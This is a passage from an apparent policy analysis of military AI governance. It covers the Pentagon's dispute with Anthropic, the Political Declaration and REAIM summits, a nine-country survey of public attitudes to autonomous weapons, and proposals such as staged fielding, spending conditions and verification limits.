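The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on it in the short term, and the dispute was mainly about who decides how Claude is used. The government has a strong claim to that authority, but it could have exercised it by buying from another supplier. Punishing a supplier for refusing gives others a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses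 in their models that testers need to know about.

A contract is a poor place for a country's main limit on autonomous weapons, because the limit stops applying when the government changes supplier. Hegseth said other suppliers were ready to step in. If lawmakers think Claude should not run autonomous weapons, they should ask whether any comparable model should, and write a rule that covers all of them.

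### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Outside the CCW, governments have also made promises to one another about military AI. The main ones, none of them legally binding, are the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and the documents from three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

| Text | What it asks of states | Support |
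|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing, training, and the ability to deactivate systems that misbehave | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Responsible use and further discussion | About 60 states, including the US and China |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Human involvement, risk assessments, and human control over nuclear weapons | About 60 states, including the US but not China |
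| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing, and sharing information about national oversight | 35 of the 85 states attending, but neither the US nor China |

The Declaration is the most practical of these texts. It asks states to train people to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias, and to test systems throughout their service life. A small country without its own policy could use it as a checklist. The United States already had similar rules, so endorsing it required few changes at the Pentagon. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

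Since then, endorsing states have met and formed working groups. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the REAIM summits, also led a resolution on military AI that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The talks have kept the subject on the agenda and given officials contacts in other countries, but it is hard to point to a weapon that any government cancelled, delayed or redesigned because of the talks.

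They also do little to slow a race. The texts contain a request that states use military AI responsibly, but no limit on how much of it they field or how quickly, and nobody inspects compliance. The drop in support at A Coruña is more worrying than the weak wording, because an agreement that neither the United States nor China accepts cannot reassure either of them about the other.

### What the public accepts

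Voters who object to what their governments are doing could also restrain them. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses were non-lethal and three involved lethal force, with different degrees of automation.

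This table gives the average ratings for three of the uses. The last column shows, also from 1 to 7, agreement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

| Country | Find supply routes in satellite images | Identify targets for air strikes | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
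| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

Of the six uses, the one without human intervention was the least popular everywhere, yet only Britain's average rating was below 4, the midpoint of the scale. (One passage in the study mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) Respondents seem to contradict themselves, since they strongly agree that machines should never decide alone but give a mildly favourable rating to a machine that does. The wording may explain some of this, because the question described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", and some people may have pictured something like the Phalanx. A question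 about a drone hunting soldiers might have received lower ratings.

The averages may also overstate support. The share of respondents who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to give no ratings, and the averages leave out anyone who gave none.

Respondents' general attitudes to AI best predicted their support for the military uses. After accounting for other attitudes, age, gender and education, Jungherr and colleagues found that respondents who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated the military uses 0.45 points higher on average. Willingness to use military force was the next best predictor, at 0.17 points. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to the overall rating, but it lowered support for the fully autonomous use.

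People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because they expect rivals to use it. If that is right, voters feel some of the same pressure as commanders. But the survey cannot test this explanation, and it had no question about whether governments are moving too fast. The results suggest that politicians would find support for keeping a person in lethal decisions, but give little reason to expect voters to slow military AI in general.

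### Practical ways to set the pace

*Staged fielding* means giving a new weapon to a few units first and expanding only if it works. Suppose an army starts with 60 example munitions and limits each to 1.7 square kilometres of countryside. Together they would pass about 300 civilian heavy vehicles, about as many as in the 299-vehicle test. The army could decide beforehand to stop the programme after two wrong strikes. This rule would stop it about 80% of the time if the true error rate were 1%, and about 4% of the time if it were 0.1%.

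Staged fielding would involve real strikes, so it cannot replace proper testing beforehand. The army also has to find out what each munition hit. That is difficult for the version with no radio link, which is a good reason to field the other versions first.

Scheduled reviews can catch slow changes that reviews of single weapons miss, but only if officials examine the whole force. The annual reviews under NSPM-11 could report how long officers spend on each target, what share of proposals they refuse, and how many staff could still do the work without the software. They should compare the results with those of five or ten years earlier, because a fall from 80 seconds per target to 64 since the previous review looks minor even if officers once spent ten minutes.

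*Spending conditions* let lawmakers enforce the results. Congress could pay for the first 1,000 drones of a type and withhold money for the next 10,000 until independent testers had reported. The defense secretary may be able to delegate authority to the Autonomous Warfare Command without new legislation, but cannot spend money that Congress has not provided. But lawmakers often want to keep factories in their districts working, and a wartime government will ask them to lift the conditions.

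*Agreed limits* are the only one of these methods that also slows a rival, but they are the hardest to verify. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked alike from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors have no such test for a drone's autonomy, because it depends on software that the owner can change after the inspectors leave. The treaty against biological weapons is also hard to verify, because much of the research has civilian uses too, and its members have never agreed on a formal inspection system.

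Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting the computing power that states use for military AI, since inspectors might be able to measure it. They admit that researchers still need to show that more computing power means more danger. Such a limit would also do little to restrict the example munition, which needs only a small computer.

States could start with promises that serve their own interests even if the other side cheats. For example, they could agree on how to report accidents before they field autonomous weapons. If a drone attacks a foreign ship by mistake, the state operating the drone may be unable to explain why the software did it, and the other government may assume the attack was deliberate. A direct line between commanders would give them a chance to prevent retaliation. For that to work, both sides need officers who can still order their own machines to stop.
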